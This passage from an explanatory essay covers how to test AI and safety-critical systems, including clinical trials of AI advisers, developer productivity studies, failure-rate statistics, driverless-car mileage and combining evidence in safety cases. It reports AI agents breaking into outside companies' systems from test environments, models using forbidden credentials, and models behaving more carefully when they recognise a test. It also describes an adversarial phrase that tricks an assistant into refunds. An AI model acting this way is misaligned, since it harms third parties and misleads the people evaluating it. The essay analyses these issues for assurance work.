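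A much larger trial in Kenya, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, followed the patients themselves. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave an AI adviser to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. The adviser, built on GPT-4o, read the officers' notes as they typed and showed a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the adviser and 2.0% of the others.

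After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the adviser, the opposite direction from the raw percentages. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and at one of them, officers with the adviser saw 329 of the 353 patients. If some clinics treat sicker people, the raw percentages mix that difference with the effect of the AI. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and in absolute terms it must be, because so few treatments failed. But the results are still compatible with the adviser preventing a large share of those failures.

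They assigned officers rather than patients to the groups because an officer would remember what the adviser had taught her when she saw her next patient. This reduces precision, since patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. With about 91 patients per officer, a correlation of only 0.01 between the outcomes of one officer's patients would make the variance 1.9 times as large, by the formula for grouped test questions. Officers at the same clinic also talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the adviser. Both make the groups more alike and can hide a real effect.

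The officers' notes did improve. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same network of clinics, had also found better notes, with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Abaluck and colleagues point out that the earlier study's reviewers worked from written records, which can't show what a clinician missed or left out. In the new trial, the notes improved but outcomes didn't, perhaps because the adviser improved the paperwork more than the care, or because the trial was too small to detect better care.

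Both African studies also bear on supervised pilots, which rely on people to filter the system's advice. In Nigeria, the workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. They judged the officer's decision to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 716. From these figures, at least 439 of the unjustified decisions must have been cases in which an officer did not fully follow good advice. People who check an AI system's work can reject useful warnings as well as miss mistakes.

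One officer did heed a warning about an infant in Nairobi. She told Michigan Public (2026) that the AI tool had helped her catch a heart defect, and that on any other day she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is consistent with the trial's average result, but it does not show how often the tool helps officers catch conditions they would otherwise miss.

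Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the adviser. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call the adviser safe, but warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Because participants had to consent, the researchers also excluded people who needed emergency care or whose mental state prevented them from consenting. The trial therefore provides no evidence about some of the patients whom bad advice could hurt most.

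Breast screening provides a clearer case of benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial's AI group, a risk score from the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University). The main result was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find between two rounds of screening. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other, or about 82 women and 93 (HealthDay, 2026).

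The MASAI trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it succeeded. Eleven fewer cancers among so many women could be luck, but other figures summarised by Epocrates show a benefit. Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers than the 73.8% found by the usual method, cleared the same 98.5% of women without cancer, and left radiologists with less to read. The difference in the share of cancers found has a p-value of 0.031, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.005 before researchers treat a new claim about AI as more than suggestive. The reduction in radiologists' work is harder to dispute. MASAI may have gone better than the chatbot study partly because a scan gives the AI the information it needs, whereas a chatbot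 relies on a patient to describe the right symptoms.

### When users will not work without the system

Users change too, and this can ruin a trial that would have worked a year earlier. In METR's first study of programmers, which Lobentanzer also reviews, 16 experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. The study randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it because checking and repairing its code took more time than the AI saved. After finishing, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

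Similar tools sped up other people's work. Freelancers given the same small web server to write finished 56% faster with an AI assistant. In a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced gained less and their work sometimes got worse. This study is a better guide than METR's for a company that wants to help its support staff, because the people and the work are more like its own.

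METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

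A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 hours in 100, or 25%. If she withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure a saving of ten hours in 70, or 14%. Randomisation cannot correct for this because it applies only to the tasks she submits. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured.

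The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, instead of deciding task by task. Developers could then no longer pick tasks to suit the assignment, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving developers fixed tasks would also prevent this selection, but it would make the trial less realistic, and realism was the reason for studying developers on their own projects.

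The same participant warned that anyone still citing the first result three months later would be making a mistake. Most trials take longer than that to publish. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a trial, which keeps the result interpretable but means it describes an old version by the time it is published.

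Findings about people may stay true longer than findings about a model. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms they think unimportant, and busy clinicians will probably keep dismissing alerts. But a newer model might ask about the missing symptom, so testers can't assume that old failures or old successes will persist.

### Harms too dangerous to try

Testers can't ethically give an AI system to people who plan to poison others and measure how many they harm. For harms this serious, testers use substitute tests, each of which depends on an assumption that the test itself can't check.

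One substitute is a harmless proxy task. Researchers recruit people without training in biology, give half of them access to the model, and ask everyone to do a laboratory exercise that needs some of the same skills as the dangerous task. They often call this an uplift study, although *Principles and Guidelines* found that leading AI organisations use the word in conflicting ways. OpenAI, for example, has used "uplift" to mean the improvement from one model version to the next.

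The assumption is that help with the safe task predicts help with the dangerous one. The study overstates the danger if the dangerous task includes an obstacle that the exercise leaves out, such as obtaining a controlled material, and understates it if real attackers are more skilled or more patient than the recruits. People in the comparison group may also secretly use another chatbot at home. Both groups then have AI help, so the difference between them shrinks and the model looks less dangerous than it is, or even safe. The same kind of contamination in a medical trial can make a useful tool look useless.

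A developer can also restrict access to vetted users, such as security firms or research hospitals. Such a trial shows how useful the model is to skilled people and what accidents they have with it. Vetting keeps out the people most likely to misuse the model deliberately, so a year without an attack by approved users is weak evidence about what would happen after a public release. The developer also has to assume that nobody steals the model or logs in with a stolen or shared password.

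Companies also often let their own staff use the system first, because staff know it well, can spot odd behaviour and can switch it off. In doing so, they assume that their employees' work resembles their customers', that staff will report what they see, and that any damage will stay inside the company.

The agent incidents of 2026 show how the last of these assumptions can fail. When agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, they harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in any trial. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered from test environments had not agreed either. The number of people a trial exposes depends on what the system can reach, so an agent with an internet connection can put outsiders at risk before it has any customers.

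These incidents are better evidence of capability than most laboratory results because they involved breaking into real companies, whose defences had no connection with the test. When a model uses forbidden credentials in a weakened sandbox, a sceptic can argue that the testers built the scenario to tempt it and that real defences would have stopped it.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of a tendency. Estimating how often agents do this requires knowing how many had a similar opportunity and did not take it, which a list of incidents does not include. The list also contains only cases that somebody noticed and a company chose to disclose. Causes are hard to establish afterwards because investigators may not get all the transcripts, as happened at first with the Hugging Face break-in.

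Developers can still use the incidents to design better tests. They can recreate the circumstances of a break-in inside a sealed simulation, run it a thousand times and count how often the break-in recurs. This gives a rate based on a known number of attempts, for a situation that testers might never have invented.

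## How much testing would show that a failure is rare?

If developers recreate the conditions of a break-in inside a sealed simulation and it doesn't happen again in 1,000 runs, they can conclude that it happens in fewer than about three runs in 1,000, but not that it never happens. The same arithmetic applies to any record without failures, whether it comes from simulations, customers, patients or cars.

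### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails a single test. If the tests are independent of one another and represent real use, the probability that the system passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it does pass them all. Testers then look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

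p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, testers can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. If they allow one failure, they need more tests to support the same bound, because the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, must equal 0.05, where p is the failure rate they want to rule out.

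| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Testers should decide beforehand how many failures they will allow. Suppose the shop plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and carries on to 4,740. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations can then pass with no failures in 2,995 tests or one in 4,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

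The shop wants to claim that its assistant makes a mistaken refund in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, so it needs almost 30,000 conversations without a mistaken refund. Customers have that many conversations in three days, but staff would need 1,000 hours to check them at two minutes each. A program could check them faster, but if it misses half of the mistaken refunds, finding none would only support a claim of fewer than one in 5,000.

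In the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser, reviewers linked no serious adverse events to it. If about half of the 9,691 patients saw an officer who had the adviser, the rate of such harm is probably below 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a health system with a million patients a year could still have about 600 cases a year.

### How long will a clean record last?

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other side and asked how long a system that has not yet failed will keep working. Suppose it fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). An assessor with no prior knowledge treats every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates look less plausible, and the probability density of λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over this density gives

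P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t + t₀)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. For a 95% chance of the system running for the next month without failing, the assessor would need to have seen 19 months without a failure.

Developers fix the faults they find, which should make the next failure less likely. Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly this improves reliability, using the record of a real program whose developers repaired it after each failure.

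| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to failure (seconds) | Running time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. An AI system may improve even more slowly, because a new instruction that stops one kind of mistaken refund can cause another.

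### Life-critical software

Some aircraft equipment must have a failure probability of about one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

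Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could avoid the wait by extrapolating from the failure rates measured during debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

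Faster testing helps when a system rarely receives inputs. If a program gets one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years fall to 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

The shop's assistant is an easier case, since testers can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the test setup and the oracle, which decides what counts as a failure. They also rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software.

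### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Google's had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

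This is the least demanding case, because it assumes nobody dies. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than the human rate.

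Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, calls one of these calculations silly because it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but 100,000 cars on public roads are already in general use, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive far enough before release.

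Ten years later, one fleet has driven far enough to test the simplest of these claims. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis have passed 10 million miles, but that total may include miles with a human supervisor, as Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

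Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymos, none considered Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers rear-ended empty Waymos. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body then struck a Waymo.

If these collisions don't count, 300 million miles give an upper limit of one death per 100 million miles, just below the 2013 human rate of 1.09. If all three count, the limit rises to 2.6, and Waymo would need about 710 million miles in total, without another death, to bring it down to the human rate. A fair comparison can't leave the three out, because the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault. Counting them in full is unfair to Waymo, though, because when two human drivers collide, the national rate spreads the deaths over both cars' miles, whereas this calculation uses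 only Waymo's.

The death rate for human drivers also changes. *Driving to Safety* expected safer vehicles to keep lowering it, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. Against that benchmark, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

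Waymo's evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Over the 271.3 million miles, its cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in three cities where no such crash occurred, but by the rule of three, the evidence is much stronger in some of these cities than in others.

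| City | Miles without a serious crash | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The limit is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, because a fleet that matched local drivers in Atlanta would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record.

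An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) confirmed the general pattern. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*).

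The crash rate also depends on which crashes are counted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error. Another driver tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would leave out an accident like this one, because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle.

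### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, which is usually far from true for AI systems. In an email that Jones quotes, Lorenzo Strigini agrees that the assumption is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that the evidence can't support even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

Test inputs are often not independent, and near-copies add little evidence that failures are rare. If the shop's 30,000 test messages are ten rewordings each of 3,000 originals, and the assistant always treats all ten alike, finding no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

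Adversaries also choose their inputs. Suppose a certain phrase always tricks the assistant into giving a refund, but ordinary customers use it only once in ten million conversations. A test of 30,000 ordinary conversations has a 0.3% chance of including it. If someone posts the phrase online and one customer in 100 tries it, the assistant will fail in one conversation in 100, even though the test result was correct for the customers it represented.

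Honest customers can change what they ask for as well. If a share w of future conversations is of a kind the shop never tested, the best limit it can state is

(1 − w) × 3/n + w

because the assistant might fail every time in the new kind. When w is 1%, the limit stays above 1 in 100 however large n is.

Waymo's driverless cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles, but mostly on city streets, so those miles provided little evidence about freeway construction zones. In November 2026, California barred the cars from the state's freeways after two incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone (Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026)).

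Strictly speaking, the count also restarts with each new version. If the shop edits the system prompt every week and has 10,000 conversations a day, each version handles at most 70,000. Even a week with no failures would only support an upper limit of about 1 in 23,000 on the failure rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. The pooled figure describes the fleet's record so far, and it is a good guide to next month's software only if the updates don't make the cars worse. Waymo assesses new releases separately.

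### Why moving the test does not help

The formula depends only on the number of independent, representative tests, so the same limit applies to laboratory evaluations and real-world trials. Laboratory tests are easy to repeat but may not represent real use. In a field trial, the number of tests grows only as fast as customers use the system, and failures have real consequences. For example, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people, on average, over the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's test.

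An assessor needs fewer tests if she already has good reason to trust the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles. The assessor states how confident she is that the vehicle meets an ambitious safety goal, and the method uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

Suppose she is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human one. The worst case consistent with that belief puts 90% of her probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. She then needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If she starts at 50%, she needs about 300 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that high prior confidence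 could make the required mileage feasible. Before the car has driven on public roads, that confidence has to come from other kinds of evidence, such as proofs about its software, reviews of its development and simulation results.

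## How much confidence do several kinds of evidence add together?

Suppose the shop has four pieces of evidence that its assistant rarely makes mistaken refunds: a proof about the payment code, a favourable process review, 30,000 test conversations without a mistaken refund, and a month-long trial with real customers. Any of them could be wrong, and how much the shop can rely on all four together depends mainly on whether they could be wrong for the same reason.

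### How the testing modes support one another

Every testing mode relies on something it cannot check. A proof about the payment code assumes that the code's specification is right, and a trial can show where the specification is wrong. If a customer in the trial receives £500 through a payment function that the specification doesn't mention, the shop learns that a rule is missing.

| Testing mode | What it assumes | What can check the assumption |
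|---|---|---|
| Theoretical analysis | The specification captures what the shop and its customers need | A real-world trial, in which people can be harmed even though the system obeys every rule |
| Process review | Careful work has produced a good system | A laboratory evaluation, in which testers count the failures |
| Laboratory evaluation | The test messages resemble real ones | A real-world trial, which supplies real messages |
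| Laboratory evaluation | The results are complete and describe the released version | A process review of the test logs and file fingerprints |
| Real-world trial | The system is safe enough to try on people | A laboratory evaluation beforehand |
| Real-world trial | Failures too rare to show up in the trial will not be disastrous | Theoretical analysis, which can rule out some of them, such as a refund above £50 |

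*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes how proofs and tests can make up for each other's weaknesses. An engineer who doubts a specification can test the system against what its users need. If she cannot test for long enough, she can add an analysis of the code.

The second mode is a real check only if it does not rely on the same assumption as the first. If the shop's staff judge the trial conversations by the specification used in the proof, they will see nothing wrong with the £500 payment.

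British engineers combined evidence in this way before anyone had a theory of it. A 1997 defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate arguments, one from logical proof and the other from statistical testing. For the reactor protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, one argument concerned the quality of the design process and the other concerned the finished system. In 2001, the Civil Aviation Authority described a version for air traffic equipment, in which a simple second argument makes up for serious weaknesses in a more extensive first one. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that nobody could say how much confidence the second argument added.

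### What a shared assumption costs

Suppose the assistant makes too many mistaken refunds, and two kinds of evidence each have a 10% chance of missing the problem. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that both rely on the same copy of the returns policy, and there is a 5% chance that this copy is out of date. If it is, both miss the problem. Each still has a 10% chance of missing it overall, so when the copy is correct, each misses it with probability (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3%. The chance that both miss it is

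0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

In general, if each kind of evidence misses the problem with probability p, and a shared assumption fails with probability s, then

P(both miss) = s + (p − s)²/(1 − s)

The first term accounts for almost all of the 5.3%. If the shop halves the chance of every other error but leaves the policy unchecked, the figure only falls to 5.1%. Halving the chance that the policy is out of date instead lowers it to 2.8%. Adding a third kind of evidence that uses the same copy of the policy only lowers the chance that all three miss the problem to 5.0%. A third kind that misses 10% of problems for unrelated reasons lowers it to 0.5%.

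These figures give the chance that a bad assistant passes. The shop wants to know how likely an assistant is to be bad once it has passed, which also depends on what the shop believed beforehand. Suppose the shop initially saw a 20% chance that the assistant was bad, and that a good assistant always passes. After two favourable results, that chance should fall to about 1.3%. If the shop wrongly treated the two results as unrelated, it would calculate 0.25%.

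Bloomfield and Littlewood apply similar reasoning to a proof and a set of tests. In their example, there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong and a 10% chance that the tests rest on a false assumption, for example about which inputs the system will receive. Even if that assumption is true, a 10% doubt remains because the number of tests is limited. To be cautious, they treat the claim as false whenever the evidence for it rests only on false assumptions. The proof alone then gives 90% confidence, and the tests alone give 81%.

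With both, the claim can be false only if the specification is wrong. If the tests are sound, a doubt of 10% remains, and if they are not, the claim counts as false. When the two assumptions are independent, the total doubt is

0.1 × (0.1 × 0.9) + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019

so confidence rises to 98.1%. If half of all wrong specifications come with a false testing assumption, the same calculation gives 94.5%. If they always do, it gives 90%, and the tests add nothing to the proof.

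A second round of testing would help less than the proof. Two sets of tests, each with its own independent assumption, give 89.1% confidence, partly because Bloomfield and Littlewood give no extra credit when both sets are sound. Treating the claim as certain in that case would raise the figure to 97.2%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent. If an engineer finds that her tests did not resemble real use, she misunderstood the system's surroundings and may have made the same mistake in the specification. Having many independent people check the work doesn't always solve this. They cite a study of measured physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world had checked one another's results for more than a century and were still overconfident about their accuracy.

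Engineers can also choose a second kind of evidence that is unlikely to fail in the same circumstances as the first. This takes more work, because evidence that depends less on assumptions usually has to be more extensive to support the same claim.

### A proof combined with tests

Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a fuller model of this combination in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In their model, an assessor evaluates the claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. She does not know the system's true failure probability S, whether its specification Z is correct, or whether the oracle O that judges the tests is correct. She sees whether engineers managed to verify the system against the specification and whether it passed n tests, then uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about all three unknowns.

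If the oracle is correct, the system passes all n tests with probability (1 − S)ⁿ, the formula behind the rule of three. If the oracle is wrong, every test looks like a success in the model, which is a cautious assumption. Verification against a wrong specification also always succeeds, while a faulty system has only a small chance of passing verification against a correct one. A wrong specification also makes a bad system more likely and may make a wrong oracle more likely.

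Littlewood and Wright calculated the assessor's doubt, the probability that the claim is false, for several sets of starting beliefs. In each case, verification succeeds and the system passes 4,602 tests. The last column shows the result of multiplying the two separate doubts as if they were independent.

| Starting beliefs | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both | Doubts multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
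| Specification and oracle each 80% likely to be correct; errors tend to coincide | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| Each 60% likely; errors tend to coincide | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Each 40% likely; errors tend to coincide | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| Specification 65% likely, oracle 50%; errors tend not to coincide | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Multiplying understates the doubt in every row, by a factor of seven in the first. In the last row, the second kind of evidence removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, but what remains is still three times what multiplication gives.

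The doubt of 0.045 in that last row is also low partly because the example assumes that errors in the specification and the oracle tend not to occur together. It puts the chance that both are wrong at 10%, compared with 17.5% if the errors were independent. (The paper's text describes the association as positive, but its results follow from a negative one.) With independent errors, the same formula gives a doubt of 0.07. With a positive association as strong as the example's negative one, it gives 0.09.

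### When good news lowers confidence

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an assessor is 99.6% confident in a system before any tests. It then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and her confidence falls to 66.8%.

This is because she did not expect such a good result. She believed that a system built to a correct specification would fail about once in 2,500 times, which is well within the limit of one in 1,000 but should still have produced about seven failures. A run with no failures had less than a 1% chance if the oracle worked, but was certain if the oracle was broken. She had given the oracle only a 0.6% chance of being wrong, but after the tests she has to raise this to 47%.

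In this example, a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, so the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. That rise accounts for nearly all of her new doubt, because a system built to a wrong specification almost certainly fails too often. A wrong oracle would not by itself make the system worse.

A successful proof can also lower confidence. In another example, 10,006 clean tests raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful verification then lowers it to 96.7%. The assessor had thought that a system had less than a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, so the pass makes her suspect that the specification is wrong. Without the tests, the same verification would have raised her confidence from 80% to 96.6%.

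Adding a second argument can lower confidence. Engineers often compare two arguments to two safety devices, either of which can prevent an accident, but such a pair of devices is at least as reliable as the better one alone.

Littlewood and Wright do not say that this happens when experts judge real systems. They note that some beliefs in their examples look unrealistic, such as near-certainty at the outset that the specification is correct. Their cautious assumption that any system will pass when tested against a wrong specification may also exaggerate the effect. In their model, clean tests can never lower confidence that a system is perfect. The model also leaves out whether test inputs represent real use, which would be a major source of doubt for most AI systems.

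The shop can still use this reasoning. If a grading program reports no mistaken refunds in 20,000 conversations when staff expected a handful, someone should check the program before trusting the result. To do this, the shop can hide 20 conversations with known mistakes among the rest. A program that misses half of all such mistakes has about a one in a million chance of finding all 20. The planted mistakes should vary, though, because a program can catch every obvious one and still misapply the rule on gift cards.

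### Assumptions that AI tests often share

Testers increasingly use one language model to judge the output of another, so different kinds of evidence are likely to share the assumption that the grader is right. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that independence is "often violated" when several measurements rely on the same dataset or AI model. The shop might use one model to grade its laboratory test conversations, flag bad replies in the trial and summarise complaints for the process reviewer. If that model misreads the returns policy, all three kinds of evidence will look better than they should.

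Basing every kind of test on the same list of threats can do similar damage. The shop's analysts draw up the list, its engineers prove that their rules block each threat, its red team tries each one, and its monitoring software raises an alarm when one occurs. An attack that nobody put on the list gets past all of them. An outside red team that has never seen the list is therefore more useful than a second internal team that works through it again.

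The shop may also use a language model to simulate customers. If the assistant runs on the same model, it may interpret the simulated messages more accurately than real ones, which would inflate its scores on every simulated test. Its performance on real messages in the trial would reveal this.

Some assumptions are about how the assistant behaves. Models often recognise when they are being tested. If the assistant acts more carefully during tests it recognises, its benchmark scores, red-team results and simulations will all make it look better than it is. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Observing the assistant with real customers would be a better check.

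The same people often produce the different kinds of evidence too. If one team writes the specification, chooses the tests and reads the trial logs, its misunderstandings will affect all three.

### Putting a number on confidence

A large safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and engineers disagree about whether to calculate a single level of confidence from them. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, considers the logic of the argument before any numerical confidence. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), recommends that each step be deductive where possible, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Reviewers then search for defeaters, specific reasons why the argument might fail.

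Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure they suggest compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

A test that every system passes scores zero, however many times anyone runs it. In the paper's example, engineers have validated an oracle on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed. The validation provides no evidence about the changed requirements, so its value for them is also zero. The same would be true if the shop had checked its grading program only against last year's returns policy.

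Once the argument is sound, assessors can estimate the overall confidence by multiplying the confidence in each claim, if the claims are independent and all of them must be true. Otherwise, they can add up the doubts about each claim, which gives an upper limit on the total doubt however the claims are related.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim is that a developer would detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument for it has seven components: three supporting claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down; a judgement for each that its evidence is reliable; and a judgement that the three claims together are enough.

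With illustrative confidence levels between 60% and 90%, multiplication gave an overall confidence of about 17%. The doubts added up to more than one, so that method could not support any confidence at all. For 95% overall confidence, the seven components would need an equal level p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 99.3%

Adding the doubts gives almost the same requirement. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future attacks, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

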